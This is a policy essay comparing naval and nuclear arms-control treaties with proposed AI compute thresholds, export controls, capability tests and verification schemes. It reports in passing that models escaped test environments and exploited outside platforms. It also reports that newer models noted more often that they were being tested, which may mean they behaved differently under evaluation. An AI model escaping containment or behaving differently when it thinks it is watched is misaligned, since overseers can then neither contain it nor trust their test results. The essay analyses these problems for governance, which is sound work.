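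In January 2026 the department changed its policy again and began to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This time the government had chosen limits that accommodated an existing chip. Nvidia's H200, already on sale elsewhere, is well below both limits and has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20.

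The result was similar to that of the treaty cruisers. Each version of the rule reduced what it counted, first the speed of the links between chips and then the speed of calculation, and designers made the rest of the chip as capable as they could. The rule limited each chip but not the number a customer could buy, so a Chinese company could make up some of the lost performance by using more chips and more electricity.

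### The same capability for less compute

Training compute can also become a less reliable measure of capability when nobody is trying to evade a rule. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, mainly because compute is expensive.

To measure this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to compare models that had taken different tests. Their statistical method places models and tests on one scale, much as a school might compare pupils who sat different exams by using those who sat both. It can then show how much less compute later models needed to reach the same point. The estimate was about a factor of six each year. If that rate continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

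10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

two years from now. It would fall below the European line of 10^25 after about fifteen months. The rate is uncertain, because it depends on the choice of models and tests, and developers may have trained later models with the tests in mind. At a factor of three a year, the same capability would still need 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years.

Either way, the calculation is about matching what a larger model has already done. It does not show that the most capable model of any given year will fall below a threshold, because developers can use what they save to build a stronger model. In 2026, however, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some leading models had been below the American threshold.

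On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10^26 operations to train. According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure includes training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning. So the models did not fall under 10^26 merely because Anthropic had left this later training out of its count.

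Four days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, had objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that this threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 associated with leading models. For most of that year's Claude models, the gap was less than a factor of ten.

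Informed outsiders had also guessed too high. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had estimated that the original training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the estimate and reconsidered the assumptions behind it, including the numerical precision, how efficiently the chips ran and the number of tokens Anthropic had used per parameter. American analysts had made a similar mistake about the Backfire.

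Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid SB 53, and a company trying to stay outside the law would be unlikely to recommend a lower threshold, as Anthropic has. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that the company had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported the bill, and that it had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see their figures.

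But the law loses coverage whatever the motive. SB 53 requires incident reports for models above 10^26 operations but only encourages them for others. McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, outside regulation. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

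Cheaper and faster chips push more models over any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a growing number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Anthropic wants California's threshold lowered. Both can be right, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP may miss a dangerous model from an efficient developer and still catch an inefficiently trained model that poses little risk. Raising the threshold would exempt more low-risk models but miss more dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

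### Pretraining loss

Kaplan was responding to a proposal for a different measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

Loss is closer to capability than compute is because it describes the model rather than the effort that went into it, so it automatically reflects more efficient training methods. But it leaves out the later stages of training, which can matter considerably. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic figures in which three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better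 loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies ran these tests under different conditions, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between the two OpenAI models fits the same pattern.

Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to intensify reinforcement learning, which might bring its own safety risks. They would be shifting effort to something the limit doesn't count, as navies did when they turned from battleships to cruisers. Nobody has yet observed this as a response to a limit, because no such limit exists. The figures do show that the uncounted stage can add a great deal.

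The measure can also be wrong in the other direction. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, while capability indicators showed no comparable acceleration. Researchers disagree about why. A limit based on loss might therefore have tightened quickly in 2026 without a matching change in what the models could do.

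Comparing companies would also require a common unit. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different collections of text, so their figures are not directly comparable, just as British "legend" tons were not directly comparable to American tons.

### Test scores

A regulator could avoid all these substitutes by testing what a model can do. SB 53 already requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their models against them, but the state does not prescribe the tests or the scores.

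A test score is still an indirect indicator. It depends on which tasks the testers chose, how much time and computing power the model had, and whether it could use tools such as a web browser. Ho and colleagues note that most tests become too easy within years or even months of their introduction. When two models both solve nearly every task, the test can no longer show that one is much stronger. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

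The other problem, which has no close equivalent among ships and missiles, is that a model can often recognise a test from its contents and may behave differently as a result. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a replayed security exercise in which newer Claude models attacked outside targets less often than older ones, and also wrote more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may reflect better conduct or, in part, recognition of the test, and the rate alone is not enough to separate the two explanations.

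A developer can run a test in good faith and publish the result accurately without knowing how far it applies to ordinary use. Japan, by contrast, knew that its cruisers were too lightly loaded during their speed trials.

Developers can also distort scores deliberately, in a direction that depends on how the scores are used. A developer that wants customers has a reason to make its model look capable, such as by training it on questions like those in the test. If a high score on a dangerous skill brought legal duties or delayed a release, the same developer would have a reason to test less thoroughly and report a weaker result. The incentive to inflate scores already exists wherever companies advertise them, while the incentive to understate them is mainly a concern about future rules and will grow as governments attach heavier consequences to the results.

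## Treaty remedies applied to AI, and where the comparison fails

Negotiators closed some of the gaps in the arms treaties by changing the counting rules, and several of their remedies could be adapted to AI. No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, but researchers have proposed treaties that would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a specified compute threshold. The thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

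The lowest compute threshold is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of a finished model above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval. The group would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, so it uses compute as "an available proxy".

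### Counting a model family at its best result

SALT II counted every missile of a type as MIRVed once the type had flown with several warheads. A similar rule for AI would use the best result that any version of a model had achieved on a test of some dangerous skill, with whatever tools and extra training helped it most. Every copy and modified version would then count as having that skill. This would stop a developer from testing a restricted version and using a stronger one. The draft treaty has a related provision that lets its technical body pause a whole class of training runs if monitoring of one run reveals worrying abilities.

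The developer would have to disclose which models it had made from which others, and every test result, including those from unreleased versions. American radars could follow a Soviet test flight without Soviet cooperation, but a company tests its models on its own computers and could skip the hardest tests to keep its count low. START dealt with a similar problem by giving most new missile types a minimum warhead count based on their throw-weight. A regulator could likewise assume that an untested model is as capable as the best known model trained with the same compute, and let the developer prove otherwise. This would still underestimate a model from an unusually efficient developer.

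The rule also needs a definition of a type. A small model trained on a larger model's answers may have much of its skill but none of its parameters. Counting the small model as a new type would let developers evade the rule, but giving it the larger model's rating could classify many harmless models as dangerous.

### Differences an inspector could see

SALT II exempted a tanker version of a bomber from its limits only if visible features showed it could not do a bomber's job. The AI equivalent would separate computers that can train large models from those that can only run finished ones. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest limiting physical features, because a state can change software as soon as the inspectors leave. For example, a ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on only those controlled by AI.

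For computers, the features to measure are the number and speed of the chips, their memory, and the links between them. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be at a declared and monitored site. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Governments would have to register the location, type and number of the chips within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

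Inside a declared data centre, training is hard to tell apart from serving customers, because a company can do both on the same chips. In reinforcement learning, a model also spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Under the INF treaty, inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25 by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who give this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see no comparable way to detect that an AI system will be harmful.

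Engineers can also make a visible difference matter less, as DeepSeek did when it trained on chips with slow links.

### Several limits at once

The naval treaties limited both tonnage and gun calibre. An AI agreement could limit total compute, later training and the speed of the computers. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training above 10^27 operations and also cap processing speed, at 10^19 operations a second in one and 10^20 in the other. At those speeds, a run would reach the total in

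10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or about three years

10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about four months

The first proposal would rely mainly on its speed limit, which would give inspectors much longer to notice a forbidden run.

More limits require more disclosure. Under the draft treaty, a government would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations before it began and hand over the training code and a compute estimate. It would also have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list.

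Each limit also needs its own definition. The draft bans "any post-training run" above 10^23 operations but does not state whether several runs on the same model are counted together. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 operations would total 9 × 10^23, nine times the limit for a single run. Each run would need approval, so the inspectors could refuse, but they would be relying on judgement rather than a counting rule.

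None of these limits covers better training methods or better data. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving even if compute is capped below what developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better methods, and *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes both this restriction and monitoring of even small chip clusters. Research is much harder to count than chips, and the draft treaty would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to monitor it.

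### Revision and escape clauses

The 1936 naval treaty let its parties exceed the limits if an outside state did. An AI limit would also have to move down as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep up, a line at 10^24 would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year. It would reach 10^22, the level at which the draft now starts monitoring, after

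ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

This would take about two and a half years at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. A successful ban on research would slow the decline.

To set the new threshold, officials would need to know how much compute the best methods require, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. The draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the change to keep an old threshold that benefited it.

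Finke proposes a five-year agreement that a state could leave at four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Four months is about the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the notice period should let the parties stay ahead of an outside state that started building one. A government could also use such a rival as a pretext for withdrawing. The fixed end date is another problem, because developers can prepare for it. Japan began building the *Yamato* within a year of the naval limits expiring.

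### Who judges a breach

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over the SS-25, partly because neither had to accept anyone else's ruling. An AI agreement could settle beforehand what evidence counts, who judges it and what happens next. The accused state would have to open the suspected site and hand over records of what its chips had done.

The draft treaty presumes that unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so accusers would not have to prove intent. Another version, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would treat a request to train as approved if the international agency did not respond within 30 days. That agency would normally share what it learned about declared runs with the other parties only if it found a violation. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China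 would receive information about declared runs from the start.

Their version leaves much of the judging to the two countries most likely to be accused. The Executive Council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so these clauses, read on their own, would let either country block an inspection of itself.

Governments may also choose not to act on violations they know about. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Britain's silence about the *Gorizia* fits that pattern, but Washington's public charges over the SS-25 and the 9M729 do not. Automatic penalties would prevent such hesitation, but they would also apply when the finding of a violation was mistaken.

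### A halt set at a compute line

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes infrastructure that would block training runs beyond a critical amount of compute. An invented example illustrates a possible drawback of such a threshold. Suppose two governments agree to stop all large training in both countries for 90 days whenever any run reaches 10^26 operations. They choose this threshold because a developer using ordinary methods would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that could break into well-protected networks unaided.

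| Developer | Operations | Is the model dangerous? | Does training halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, before the run is finished |
| Wasteful | 2 × 10^26 planned | No | Yes, a false alarm |
| Efficient | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No, a missed model |
| State-backed | 9.9 × 10^25 | Not yet | No |

Say a halt costs $30 billion in idle chips and delayed products, and would prevent $1,000 billion of damage if the model really was dangerous. Halting is worthwhile if the chance *p* that the alarm is real satisfies

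*p* × 1,000 > 30, or *p* > 3 percent

On these figures, the governments should accept about 32 false alarms for every real one, but they probably would not. After a few halts over harmless models, companies would press the governments to ignore the next alarm, and each government might suspect the other of using the halts to catch up.

The efficient developer's model does not trigger a halt, so the cost is the full $1,000 billion. To catch it, the governments would have to lower the line to 3 × 10^25. Ordinary developers would then trigger halts at a quarter of the compute they need to build a dangerous model.

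The state-backed developer has built to the limit without breaking any rule. If it trains at 10^24 operations a day, its government could withdraw from the agreement and have the dangerous model three weeks later. In the meantime, the developer can spend its money on better data and experiments, which don't count toward the limit. Inspectors might not be sure that it had stopped. If it had secretly continued to 1.2 × 10^26 operations but reported 9 × 10^25, its figure would be 25 percent too low, which is within the 30 percent error that the European guidelines accept in an honest estimate.

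The governments could instead use a lower threshold to trigger an inspection, and halt training only if tests found a dangerous ability. The draft treaty works roughly this way between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. This approach would cause fewer false alarms, but the halt would then depend on tests that a model might recognize as tests.

### Opposing readings of the naval record

In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, supports talks with Beijing but opposes any binding agreement. It cites the Washington treaty as a warning, arguing that the treaty led the other navies to plan around limits that Japan then abandoned, which favoured the country willing to leave. Its other example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building a huge weapons programme.

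The naval argument is partly right, since the *Yamato* entered service well before the American ships designed to the higher limit. But Congress also held the Americans back by not paying for all the ships the treaties allowed. Japan also gave two years' notice before leaving the treaty system. The biological weapons case is closer to what R Street fears from AI, since a hidden laboratory is much easier to conceal than a battleship.

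R Street also objects that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because a model's parameter count doesn't track its capability. The main proposals count training compute instead. Compute is also an imperfect measure, but so was tonnage, as Hoover and his admirals knew in 1929.

Scher and colleagues use the same treaty as a drafting precedent. It set limits below what navies already had, so its parties had to scrap dozens of capital ships, and it required them to declare their ships and report replacements. The draft AI treaty would similarly set its limit below the compute of many existing models and require a register of chips. Scher and colleagues say the precedent shows that governments can agree to such a rule, but not that the rule will work. Japan's declarations under the 1930 treaty support that caution, because they contained false figures that no other party could check.

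The scrapping precedent does not apply well to AI, because breaking up a battleship removed it from the navy, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model can keep a copy. The group accepts that governments cannot stop people from using models already released, so it proposes a separate limit on training them further.

The treaties look more successful when judged by the spending they prevented. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, draw on historians of the interwar navies, including Maiolo, to conclude that the agreements held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though other kinds of arming continued. Spies and newspapers could count big ships under construction but could not detect small excesses of tonnage. The Admiralty considered these excesses marginal and expected to notice a large one. Finke also refers to the treaty's "relative success".

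This reading fits the evidence on numbers and cost better than R Street's does. Japan's overweight cruisers did not cancel the effect of the limits. Whether an AI agreement could tolerate similar cheating depends on its purpose. If two countries want to spend less on a race, a model 20 percent over the limit does little harm. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence from ever being built, so a single successful violation would defeat the agreement. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons. Limiting a capable state to a hundred weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the limit is zero.

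### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms agreement must let each side detect cheating well enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides will not reach an agreement.

They use this to explain why the naval treaties had no inspections. In the early 1930s the Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Limits on battleships were still possible because navies could watch one another's shipyards from outside, but limits on aircraft were not, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers.

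Negotiators can sometimes reduce this conflict, as they did in the INF treaty. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

AI makes the conflict more severe in one respect. Someone with full access to a trained model could leave with a working copy, which an inspector measuring the *Bismarck* could not have done. The draft treaty therefore has inspectors examine code and data on site and forbids them to remove storage devices. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could check compliance and report only the result. That could work for AI too, if both governments believed the third party was impartial and could keep secrets.

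Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for technical ways to check compliance without exposing such secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declared computing was what it claimed, and also that it had no undeclared computing. The paper describes six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
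- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but a cheat could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems. The plan also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous project might eventually be too small to be covered. As the group acknowledges, proving that a model used fewer operations than a set limit does not prove that it is safe.

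Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found plausible similarities between verifying AI treaties and verifying nuclear ones. In both fields, inspectors have to protect secrets, deal with well-funded cheats and account for items that also have civilian uses. But Baker thought governments would be less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI, because they gave its security risks a fairly low priority. Baker expected this difference to shrink if the risks became more pressing.

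Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, the conditions under which verification has worked before. This may be true of a secret government project on its own site, but it seems less likely for a company that develops its strongest models in the same data centres it uses to serve customers.

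### Less time to respond

Battleships took years to build, so a navy that discovered a secret one had time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly a country that secretly broke an agreed pause in AI development could catch up with its rival. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Both stop improving their models, but the compute they own keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it resumes after one year, it takes 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

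A fixed standard for detecting violations would therefore stop working. Finding a secret project within ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year into it, a follower whose project went undetected for ten months would already have overtaken the leader.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race, which follows if the cheat is caught in time, is worth 1.0. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

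3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* ≤ 2.5, or *q* ≥ 0.32

A chance of about one in three is therefore enough. But as the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to achieve that chance in fewer months, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Closer rivals have less time. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much compute, could catch up in 4.4 months.

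These figures are illustrative. Gan chose the values of cooperation and cheating rather than estimating them, and the dates change considerably with the assumptions. The model also leaves out two of the main difficulties, false alarms and the danger of exposing secrets to inspectors.

The basic mechanism is still plausible as long as chip production continues. Ten years without new battleships probably made a secret building programme slower, because shipyards lost skilled workers and equipment. A pause in AI training would have the opposite effect if factories kept delivering chips. The draft treaty would track new chips and send most of them to monitored sites, which would make a secret project harder to start. But a government that later seized the monitored chips on its own territory would have more of them for each year the pause had lasted.
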